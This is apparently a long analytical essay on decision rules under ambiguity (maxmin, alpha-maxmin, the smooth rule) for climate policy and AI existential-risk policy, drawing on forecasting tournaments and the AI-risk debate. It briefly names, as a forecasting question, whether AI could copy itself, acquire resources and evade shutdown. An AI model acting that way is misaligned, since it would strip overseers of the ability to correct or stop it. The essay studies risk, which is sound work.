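*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon, 2016) allows each citizen to have a range of probabilities. It asks a government to follow a unanimous preference only if each citizen's preference holds throughout that citizen's range. When tastes are diverse enough, a government that follows this principle maximises a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities and uses only probabilities that every citizen considers possible. If Ann's range were 50 to 90 percent and Bob's were 30 to 60, the government would stay between 50 and 60. When the ranges do not overlap, the paper uses a weaker principle, which applies only to choices where citizens share tastes and allows the government to use mixtures of their probabilities. Neither principle determines how averse the government should be to the remaining ambiguity, because both concern preferences that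 hold for every probability in a range.

### Deciding without a chosen degree

A government may not need an exact α if it can report which policy is best at each value. In van der Ploeg and Rezai's comparison, pricing carbon is best whenever α is above about 0.29. In Athanassoglou and Bosetti's solar study, doubling the research budget is best unless α is above about 0.93, even when every possible weighting of the experts is allowed. People with very different attitudes to ambiguity could therefore agree on each of these policies. Because the thresholds depend on the set of models, the government should publish that set with the thresholds.

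One policy beats another at every α if both its worst and its best expected utilities are higher, because an alpha-maxmin score is a weighted average of the two. Bardier and colleagues' criterion identifies such cases by comparing both utilities. The winning policy may still be worse under some models. For example, if policy X is worth 90 under model A and 60 under model B, and policy Y is worth 50 and 85, X wins at every α although Y is better under model B. A government that averages across the models by probability and considers model B very likely would choose Y.

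A more cautious test rejects a policy only if some rival beats it under every model. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff applied this test to public research spending on solar power, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. Three levels of spending on each give 243 possible portfolios. The researchers combined three teams' surveys of technology experts with the damage estimates from DICE, FUND and PAGE, which gave nine sets of beliefs. For each set, they added up the expected costs of abatement, climate damage and research.

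| Carbon tax per tonne of CO2 | Portfolios that no rival beats under all nine |
|---|---|
| $125 | 16 |
| $50 | 37 |
| None | 56 |

A government using averaging, maxmin, alpha-maxmin or the smooth rule would choose a portfolio from these lists, whatever its degree of ambiguity aversion. With the $125 tax, all sixteen portfolios include high spending on solar power and electricity from biomass, so the government can decide on those two technologies without choosing a coefficient of ambiguity aversion or weighting the experts. The lists are longer under weaker climate policies because emissions and damage are higher, so disagreement about damage matters more.

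The test leaves other questions open, because the sixteen portfolios cost between $81 million and $511 million a year and include every level of spending on nuclear power. DICE mostly favours high nuclear spending, while FUND and PAGE mostly favour a medium level. Adding models would not remove any portfolio from the list and might add some. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné (2012), in *Economic Policy when Models Disagree*, object that there can be many unbeaten policies and that they may do badly under some models.

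They also doubt that the more sophisticated ambiguity rules are ready to represent collective preferences, and propose a method that needs no utility function for the policymaker. Officials first score each model's forecast under the current policy, giving unacceptable forecasts negative scores. They then state how much they would pay to escape the current situation, an amount that a vote or survey could establish. Finally, they look for a policy whose new forecasts are worth exactly that amount.

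In a version of their example, the current policy scores −4 under model 1 and 10 under model 2. Extra effort a, between 0 and 1, changes the scores to −4 + 12a and 10 − 6a. Officials judge a policy by its lower score, and will pay 4 to escape the current worst score of −4. Two levels of effort give a lower score of exactly 4:

| | Effort | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 |
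| Solution 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Maxmin | 0.78 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Both solutions make every forecast acceptable. Compared with maxmin, full effort scores 1.3 points lower in the worst case but 2.7 points higher if model 1 is right. Barrieu and Sinclair-Desgagné acknowledge that averaging with suitable weights, or maxmin with a smaller set, could lead to similar policies. Their method doesn't require specifying those weights or that set.

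However, officials who say what they would pay to escape two conflicting forecasts already express an attitude to ambiguity, even if nobody records it as a coefficient. The method also doesn't determine which of the two solutions to choose, and sometimes it has no solution. For example, if the current policy scored −8 under model 1, officials would be willing to pay 8, but no level of effort would raise the lower score above 4. They would then have to settle for less or find a better policy.

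## Is it rational for a policymaker to be averse to ambiguity?

Many economists hold that people should not be averse to ambiguity, because only expected utility satisfies Savage's axioms. Their opponents reply that the axioms require precise beliefs even where the evidence cannot support them. Experiments on people's actual choices cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what people ought to choose.

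### When the evidence does not support a number

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that inventing a probability can be less rational than admitting ignorance. They imagine a health official who must decide whether to give newborns an extra vaccine. It prevents deaths from a virus but may cause others, and nobody knows either rate. Some babies will probably die whatever she decides, and she will have to face their parents. To satisfy Savage's axioms, she must act as though she had exact probabilities, but almost any consistent probabilities would satisfy them. Even someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless, and so never changes his mind, can satisfy the axioms. They conclude that rational beliefs must fit both the evidence and each other, and that these requirements can conflict.

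They do not claim that maxmin is perfectly rational. The official could fall back on common medical practice, which risks a bias towards the status quo, or plan for the worst case, which violates the sure-thing principle. They think that some situations allow no perfectly rational choice and that she has to judge which fault is less serious.

They also think that the axioms are less compelling when nobody will ever learn which state of the world was true. A president who goes to war never finds out what peace would have brought. Yet a state in Savage's theory must specify the result of every option, and the axioms require a ranking of every conceivable way of assigning outcomes to states. Even a choice between two colours and two urns offers four real bets but requires a ranking of sixteen hypothetical ones.

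Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who defend the Bayesian side, acknowledge in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. But a set of priors raises the same difficulty. It may be impossible to justify a 90 percent probability that a hostile country will soon have nuclear weapons, but a range of 20 to 90 percent also needs justification, and a maxmin decision may depend entirely on one end of it. The range is easier to defend only because fewer experts will object to it.

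### Convincing people who hold other models

Another reason for public officials to avoid arbitrary numbers is that they must answer to people who believe different models. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish choices an official can convince others are right from choices others cannot convince her are wrong. They compare the two to criminal and civil trials. A criminal court acquits unless guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil court has no such default and must find for one side. In their theory, the official can convince everyone only of the rankings that the unanimity rule supports, and she uses maxmin for the remaining choices.

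In the first worked example, unanimity ranks none of the three policies and maxmin selects strict action. A policymaker who follows maxmin can promise an expected utility of at least 65, whichever model is right. But people who believe the mild model expect 70 from strict action when another policy would have given them 100, and they have no reason to accept that only the severe model should count. A policymaker who averages can at least tell them that she gave both models equal weight. The need to justify a choice is therefore a good reason to publish the results for each model, but not a reason to prefer maxmin to averaging.

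### A plan that a maxmin chooser abandons

The main case against ambiguity aversion concerns decisions over time. Gilboa and Schmeidler had proposed that a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains what it implies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that the usual choices at Ellsberg's urn fail this test once information arrives in stages. Their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, is a draft of the critique they published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*.

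Their example uses Ellsberg's original numbers, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Winning is worth 90 points. Someone draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, the chooser wins. If not, she names red or black and wins if she is right. She uses maxmin and thinks any mix of black and yellow is possible.

Before the announcement, a plan to name black amounts to a bet on black or yellow, which has exactly a two-thirds chance. A plan to name red amounts to a bet on red or yellow, which has only a one-third chance if the urn holds no yellow balls. She therefore plans to name black. If she then hears that the ball is not yellow, and the urn holds b black balls, the chance of red becomes 30/(30 + b), which lies between one third and one. The chance of black lies between zero and two thirds. Her worst cases are now:

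| | Before the announcement | After hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Name red | 30 | 30 |
| Name black | 60 | 0 |

She names red and abandons her plan. Black was attractive only because yellow hedged it, and the announcement has removed the hedge.

This can make her lose points for certain. Suppose she can either take a bet on red or yellow for free, or give up 3 points to play the game with the announcement. She expects to name black, so she gives up the 3 points, since 57 is better than 30. But she then names red, which gives her the same bet on red or yellow and leaves her 3 points worse off than if she had taken it for free, whatever the colour of the ball.

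If she foresees that she will change her mind, she avoids that trap but has a reason to avoid information. Choosing before the announcement is worth 60 points to her and choosing after it is worth 30, so she would give up as many as 30 points not to hear it. Someone who gives each colour a probability of one third has no such reason, because both plans are worth 60 beforehand and both colours are worth 45 after hearing that the ball is not yellow.

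The problem disappears if the announcement reveals the ball's exact colour, or only whether it is red. It arises when news resolves some but not all of the ambiguity, as scientific evidence usually does.

Philosophers have found similar effects with imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a range instead of a single number. They use the term dilation for cases where evidence makes a precise belief vague. Suppose someone learns whether the result of a fair coin toss matches the answer to a yes-or-no question about which she knows nothing. Before she learns this, her probability for heads is exactly one half. Afterwards it is the whole range from 0 to 1, whether or not they match. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, accept that people with imprecise beliefs may sometimes avoid free evidence, but they prefer decision rules that permit this to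 rules that require it. By that standard, maxmin does badly in the urn example.

### What each way out costs

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi accepts their examples but rejects their conclusion. People would like to be free to have any attitude to ambiguity, to carry out their plans, and to ignore events and prizes that are no longer possible. No theory can fully allow all three, and he regards the choice of what to give up as a matter of taste.

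Siniscalchi's own solution is for the chooser to predict what she will later do and pick the best plan that she will actually carry out. She never ends up with a bet that is worse in every case, but she may refuse information. Siniscalchi denies that this shows a dislike of information, because she is weighing the information against the ability to commit. If she could commit to naming black, the announcement would do her no harm. He also gives a variant in which information is useful. Without the announcement, she can choose only between a bet on red or yellow, worth 30, and a bet on black alone, worth 0. With the announcement and the power to commit, she could reach 60. Without that power, she will name red and stay at 30, so the information gains her nothing.

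Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that smokers throw away their cigarettes because they cannot reason themselves out of an addiction, whereas anyone can revise a decision rule. Siniscalchi sees no useful difference, since the chooser has already reconsidered her preferences and kept them. For a government, the difficulty with planning ahead is practical. It would have to bind its successors by law or sometimes decline a free study, and it would struggle to defend declining the study to a parliament.

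Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose that the chooser update her beliefs in whatever way preserves her plan. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, she would discard every prior with fewer than 15 black balls. Naming black is then worth 30 in the worst case, the same as naming red, so she is willing to follow her plan. But the cutoff of 15 comes from the plan, not from the announcement. Her choice can also depend on money already spent. If the prize for yellow costs 27 points, she pays and later names black. If it costs 31, she does not pay and later names red, although she hears the same news and chooses between the same two colours in both cases. Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings. In his example, whether a person who updates this way perceives ambiguity after the same news depends on a prize she can no longer win.

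Another way to prevent the reversal is to make the set of priors rectangular, by adding every combination of one prior's chance of yellow with another's chance of red if the ball is not yellow. The probability of red then ranges from one ninth to one, although the chooser knows it is one third. With this larger set, the plan to name black is worth 0 from the start and the plan to name red is worth 30, so she plans to name red and does. She becomes consistent by ignoring the one thing she knew about the urn, the proportion of red balls. She also loses the preference that Ellsberg's subjects showed for the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow.

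The recursive smooth model makes a chooser consistent without any such restriction on the priors. Suppose she gives equal weight to two possible urns, one with 60 black balls and one with 60 yellow, and has an exponential φ with θ at 0.05. Working backwards, she sees that she will name red after the announcement, so she plans to do that and never abandons the plan. But this plan is worth only about 46 points, while a bet on black or yellow without the announcement is worth 60, so she would still give up as many as 14 points to avoid the free information.

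Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard the ambiguity-averse choices people make at Ellsberg's urn as a mistake. They suggest that people carry over a habit of suspicion from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet often knows more than the person taking it or can influence the odds. Siniscalchi doubts that a mistake of this kind explains results from so many countries and age groups, and notes that some experiments have tried to control for it. The suggestion can still help governments judge when suspicion is warranted. An official has good reason to be suspicious of a model that a polluting firm has paid for, but that reason doesn't extend to the climate itself, because no opponent sets its sensitivity after seeing her policy.

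### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that people's unanimous wishes carry no weight if their reasons conflict. If he is right, a government may be no safer following those wishes than choosing among people's models. His argument applies even if each person is a perfect Bayesian. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Ann and Bob's agreement about the dam in the previous section is another example.

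People may prefer the same option only because their differences in beliefs and tastes offset each other. To exclude such spurious unanimity, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require a government to follow a unanimous preference only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. If the government also satisfies Savage's axioms, it maximises a weighted sum of citizens' utilities, using a weighted average of their probabilities. Spurious unanimity therefore gives a government no reason to become ambiguity-averse.

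Unanimity among expert models is more reliable than unanimity among voters, provided that the government uses one utility function to evaluate policies under all the models. If a policy has higher expected utility than its rival under every model, it also does under every weighted average of the models. This argument fails for the dam because Ann and Bob have different goals as well as different beliefs. An official can therefore rely on a result that holds under all her climate models, but she should ask why voters with opposed interests support the same project.

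### One decision or thousands?

Governments make thousands of decisions, and caution that looks sensible in each one can be wasteful overall. Suppose one ministry's programme gains 15 if the climate becomes drier and loses 10 if it becomes wetter, and another ministry's programme does the opposite. Models put the chance of a wetter climate between 10 and 80 percent. The programmes' worst expected values are −5 and −7.5, so if each ministry applies maxmin to its own programme, both programmes are rejected. Together, they would gain 5 in either climate. A government that used a single probability would always accept at least one, because the first has a positive expected value if the chance of a wetter climate is below 60 percent, and the second does if it is above 40 percent.

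In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga used a pair of bets with these payoffs to argue that rational people should have precise probabilities. A maxmin government would accept both programmes if it assessed them together, so the loss comes from assessing them separately. But real governments divide decisions among ministries, and averaging then protects them better than maxmin does.

Errors can also cancel across unrelated decisions. Suppose a government considers 100 projects that cost 10 each and return 30 if they succeed, and its models put each chance of success between 20 and 60 percent. Maxmin assigns every project an expected loss of 4 and rejects them all. If the true chances average 40 percent, the government could expect to gain 200 by accepting them all, since overestimates for some projects would offset underestimates for others. The errors don't cancel if all the projects depend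 on the same climate sensitivity, because the projects will succeed or fail together. Choosing an emissions path for the whole century is a single decision, so there are no others to offset a mistake.

### Should climate policy account for ambiguity?

Heal and Millner (2015) argue in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?* that it is rational for a policymaker to be averse to ambiguity, partly because the stakes of climate policy are so high. Even a model that reproduces the past century may fail in the next one, yet expected utility requires a government to treat an average of such models like a distribution from a single well-tested model. Heal and Millner find this acceptable for private decisions and for those with a marginal effect on society's welfare, but they call it "at best bold, and at worst dishonest" when plausible models disagree substantially and the future of humanity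 is at stake.

They claim that different problems may call for different axioms. They call it "a defensible view" to accept that the probabilities are hard to specify and specify them anyway for the sake of consistency. They also do not regard people who obey the sure-thing principle at Ellsberg's urn as irrational.

Savage's axioms have been compared with Euclid's. For almost 2,000 years mathematicians thought it absurd to doubt that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through a given point. In the eighteenth century the Jesuit priest Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri assumed the opposite, hoping to reach a contradiction, and unknowingly proved some of the first theorems of a new geometry. Euclid's geometry still works well at small scales, as expected utility may for small decisions. But the comparison is limited, because physicists could show by measurement that the new geometry describes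 the universe, while no measurement can show which axioms people's choices ought to obey.

By their standard, a government could use an averaged carbon price to assess a regulation on refrigerators and an ambiguity-averse decision rule to choose its emissions path. The two decisions are not fully separate, because the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide depends on that path.

### Does risk aversion already do the work?

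A Bayesian can agree with Heal and Millner about the stakes and still object that the utility function already accounts for them. Suppose consumption will be 100 under a mild model and 50 under a severe one, with equal weights. The average is 75. With risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/consumption, and the prospect is worth the same as a certain 66.7. Adding the smooth rule with Millner and colleagues' typical ambiguity aversion coefficient of 10 lowers this to about 53.3, barely above the worst case. The Bayesian would keep the value at 66.7, the same as for a coin toss between 100 and 50, because people face the same chances of the same outcomes in both cases.

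Berger and Marinacci point out that the smooth rule does not formally count the same caution twice, because φ reflects only the aversion to model uncertainty that exceeds ordinary risk aversion. In practice, analysts can easily double count. If they infer risk aversion from investment or insurance choices, where people seldom know the odds, the estimate may already include some aversion to ambiguity, and a concave φ then adds it again. A ministry similarly counts caution twice if it includes a doubtful severe model to be on the safe side and then applies maxmin.

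A government could instead express all its caution through higher risk aversion, but in standard climate models the coefficient of risk aversion also determines how much less a dollar is worth to richer people. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, raising the coefficient from 2 to 12 raises the growth-related part of the discount rate from 4 to 24 percent, which makes almost any harm to later generations negligible. Economists can avoid this by using preferences that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time. A Bayesian government can then be as cautious as it likes about catastrophe without a concave φ, provided it is equally cautious when the odds are known.

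## How do the camps in the dispute over AI risk differ from rival climate models?

Some specialists put the chance that AI will destroy human civilisation this century at one in five or higher, while other careful forecasters put it near one in a thousand. A government could treat the two groups as two models and apply the rules described above, but the rules need inputs that climate models supply and the AI camps mostly don't.

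### How far discussion moved the two groups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in the spring of 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. They debated whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median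 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, since both groups could summarise the opposing case well.

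The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would bring them closer together. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One typical pair answered as follows:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
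| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between the two participants is now 22.7 points. It would widen to about 30 if testers found the abilities and narrow to about 19 if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's odds into a 22 percent chance of the finding, and expect the gap to shrink by about 5 percent, or one point. If they used the concerned participant's own estimate of 31.5 percent instead, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because people who update consistently can't expect to change their minds in a known direction.

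The answers to other questions would probably widen the gap between the groups. The question with the strongest effect was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. In one pair, the concerned participant's estimate would fall from 30 percent to 15 if the researchers did and rise to 34 if they didn't, while the sceptic's would not change. Both participants thought the researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, so they expected the gap between them to widen.

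Economic growth above 15 percent in any year before 2070 would also divide the groups. Ten of the 22 participants would take it as a sign of greater danger. Eight would take it as a sign of less danger, for instance because it would show that people can control powerful AI. The other four would not change their forecasts.

### The camps in 2025 and 2026

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the sceptical position more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because firms and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They also think that people can keep control of it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they accept that criminals can misuse AI before it is widely adopted,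 but they still prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting the technology.

The opposing camp includes the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, eventually producing systems that overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

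Yet the two camps agree about the near future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both describe a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI systems should not control critical infrastructure.

Surveys suggest that many experts hold some version of one view or the other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters overlap. Some 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about 10 percent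 of the people Field contacted replied.

Experts and superforecasters no longer differ much about the pace of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups give a median probability of 80 percent that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. AGI here means a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at reasonable cost. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The update contains no forecasts of extinction, so it doesn't show whether the groups have also converged on the danger. In 2023, both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with medians of 88 and 90 percent, but their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold.

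### One probability for all policies

Each of the decision rules starts from the expected utility of every policy under every model. Suppose a government is considering a restriction on AI that costs k, and an existential catastrophe would cost L. Under camp m's beliefs, the restriction is worthwhile if

[p_m(no restriction) − p_m(restriction)] × L > k

A climate economist can run a model once for each emissions path and compare the results. An AI forecaster usually gives a single probability, which averages over the policies the forecaster expects governments to adopt. The risk with a particular restriction, or without it, can't be worked out from that average. Someone who thinks a restriction would lower the risk from 20 percent to 19 has less reason to support it than someone who thinks it would lower the risk from 5 percent to 1. No decision rule can rank the policies without estimates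 of the risk under each one.

The 2023 project seems to supply some of them. The median concerned participant put the risk at 9 percent if countries enforced a six-month pause in AI development by 2030, and at about 22 percent if they didn't. For the median sceptic, the figures were 0.09 and 0.10 percent. But Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated such conditions as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030. For example, governments might pass a strict law because AI had become frightening, so the law could be associated with a higher risk even if it made people safer. A climate economist avoids this problem by setting the emissions path directly in the model, so the difference between two runs is the effect of the policy.

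The camps may also disagree about whether a policy helps or harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting who can obtain powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would make matters worse if AI is a normal technology, because a few companies would dominate the market. Under Millner and colleagues' condition, ambiguity aversion favours a policy that helps most in the models with the lowest welfare. The camps' headline probabilities show which one expects lower welfare, but not which one expects the policy to help.

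### No shared theory and little to check

Climate models share basic physics, and researchers can check them against past temperatures, which is how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change identified the models that overestimated warming. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise theory, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. Their earlier essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concludes that estimates of this risk lack the justification that policymaking requires. A Bayesian can still use the estimates as degrees of belief, but has little evidence for deciding how much weight to give each one.

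The test that admits models according to how well they fit past data would hardly ever exclude either camp, and a catastrophe would settle the dispute too late to be useful. If the concerned camp's 20 percent risk is spread evenly over 2023 to 2100, that camp gives a 97 percent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, while the sceptics give nearly 100 percent. After ten such years, a government that began with equal weights on the two camps would lower its weight on the concerned camp only from 50 to 49.3 percent.

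Progress in AI doesn't do much to show which camp is right either. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how slowly capabilities affect society. They do accept one test, which their view would fail if AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can were developed and in use within a decade.

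### Different concepts, dates and values

Two climate models can disagree about sensitivity, but a degree of warming is the same quantity in both. The AI camps often lack common terms. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent, while the AI Futures Project's forecast depends on the concept. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises of the AI-risk debate into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Rival priors can represent the factual and causal disagreements, but a government has to settle the definitions and values before it can apply any of the decision rules.

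Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That is a good reason not to write a scenario that blends them, but a government can still calculate a policy's expected utility under each worldview separately and then take a weighted average. The greater obstacle is that Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no probabilities, so an analyst would have to invent them. Entering zero would misrepresent their view, because they expect accidents, misuse and growing inequality.

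The size of the disagreement also depends on the outcome and the period. These are the groups' median forecasts from 2023:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of those outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

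The very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The camps' forecasts are therefore far apart for a government that considers only this century, but close for one that gives very bad outcomes equal weight whenever they occur in the next thousand years. The discount rate thus partly determines how much ambiguity a government faces, regardless of how averse to ambiguity it is.

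Differences in values can also distort the comparison. Some people regard extinction as incomparably worse than any other disaster because it would prevent all future lives, while others give great weight to freedom from state control. If each camp supplied its own utilities, maxmin would favour whichever camp used the largest negative numbers. The government therefore has to take only probabilities from the camps and apply one utility function to all of them.

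### Counting heads

The 2023 project cannot show how common either view is, because the researchers chose participants for their disagreement. The sceptics had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the earlier tournament, and the researchers expected the concerned participants to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the work, recommended many of the concerned participants. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the group that most strongly rejected the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks, but they were at most about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship. They also knew far more of the field's concepts than other respondents, which may be a cause of their concern or a result of it.

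Members of a camp also pay attention to each other. Apart from the question about growth by 2070, each group's most informative question was whether its own peers would change their minds. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6 percent if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and at 32 percent if they didn't. The sceptics would put it at 1 percent if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reached 5 percent, and at 0.02 percent otherwise. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means eleven similar forecasts provide much less evidence than eleven independent ones.

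The rules differ in how much the size of each camp matters. If a government gives each camp half the weight, the average risk of existential catastrophe is about 10 percent. If it gives each person equal weight instead, and nine in ten of those it consults are sceptics, the average is about 2 percent. A camp could then change the average by recruiting more members. Maxmin over the camps ignores their size, but if each person counts as a separate model, a single extreme member can determine the result.

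### A set that ages in months

Forecasts about AI change much faster than estimates of climate sensitivity. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that matches the best humans at nearly everything. By November their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. But *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that every forecaster in its collection who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which uses a revised model, also gives slightly earlier dates.

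AI can come close to a year-end forecast while the survey is still open. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

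The recursive smooth rule is hard to apply amid rapid change because it assumes that a government knows today which models it will weigh later. Bayes' rule can shift weight between models on the list, but it can't add one that nobody has thought of. Frequent news doesn't guarantee useful learning either. In Jensen and Traeger's climate model, ambiguity does little harm because the government learns about climate sensitivity and can still respond. An AI policymaker may learn every month how capable the systems are but remain just as unsure whether people can control them.

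### Where the two disputes are alike

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Damage functions that nearly agree at 2°C of warming diverge widely at 5°C, which is far beyond the data. The AI camps likewise make similar forecasts for the next few years and very different ones for the end of the century. Climate models are not independent of one another either, and disagreement over the discount rate is partly about values.

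Some AI forecasts can also be scored. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters predicted and five years earlier than the experts did. Most of the questions from the 2023 project will have answers by the end of 2030. These scores are better evidence of who understands the pace of AI than of who is right about catastrophe, because people can agree about the pace and still disagree about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* leaves open how much success on the 2030 questions should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

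The closest climate parallel is probably the interviews about the Atlantic circulation, in which scientists also gave widely differing personal judgements about an event without a modern precedent. But the interviewers asked for the event's probability at each level of warming, which emissions policy can influence, so Berger and colleagues could calculate what each expert's beliefs implied for abatement. Forecasters can answer conditional questions about AI too. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of several hypothetical scenarios. Those scenarios concern how fast AI advances, so a government would still need forecasts for scenarios that differ only in its own policy.

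## What would these rules recommend about AI risk?

Few researchers have applied these rules to AI policy. Most of their work either assumes which policy has the best worst case or deals with something other than catastrophe. No published study appears to rank AI policies using the outcomes that both the worried and the unworried camps expect from each policy.

### Published applications

The most explicit use of maxmin is in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), on low-quality AI-generated content. In its model, a government sets taxes, caps and other instruments to maximise the lowest expected welfare across a set of probability distributions. The paper calls the resulting policy "inherently more precautionary", with higher taxes, stricter caps and more reliance on standards for recording where content came from. "Inherently" is too strong, because aversion to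 ambiguity about a remedy's effects can lead to a weaker policy. For example, if the models differed mainly on how much useful content a tax would suppress, maxmin could favour a lower tax.

Tokson (2024), a law professor, applies maxmin, also called maximin, to catastrophe in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson is responding to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson argues that when a technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst case, which means regulating AI now. But Tokson assumes that regulation has the best worst case, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute for strict limits on access.

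Tokson also argues that people can estimate extinction risk by multiplying the probabilities of its components, such as developing superhuman AI and failing to align it, each of which has some precedent. If that works, the government has a single probability and less need for maxmin.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, also starts from unquantifiable uncertainty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Howell argues that regulation designed for known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, so society will have to learn from some harm, and rules should be specific to each use of AI.

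Philosophers and forum writers have applied alpha-maxmin to donors who choose between reducing existential risk and a surer cause, such as health. The recommendation depends on what the donor is unsure about. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth 100 and the health project is worth 2. If a project to prevent extinction would certainly work but may be unnecessary, its lowest value is 100 and the health project's is 2, so maxmin favours preventing extinction. If extinction is certain without the project but the project may fail, its lowest value is 0, so maxmin favours the health project.

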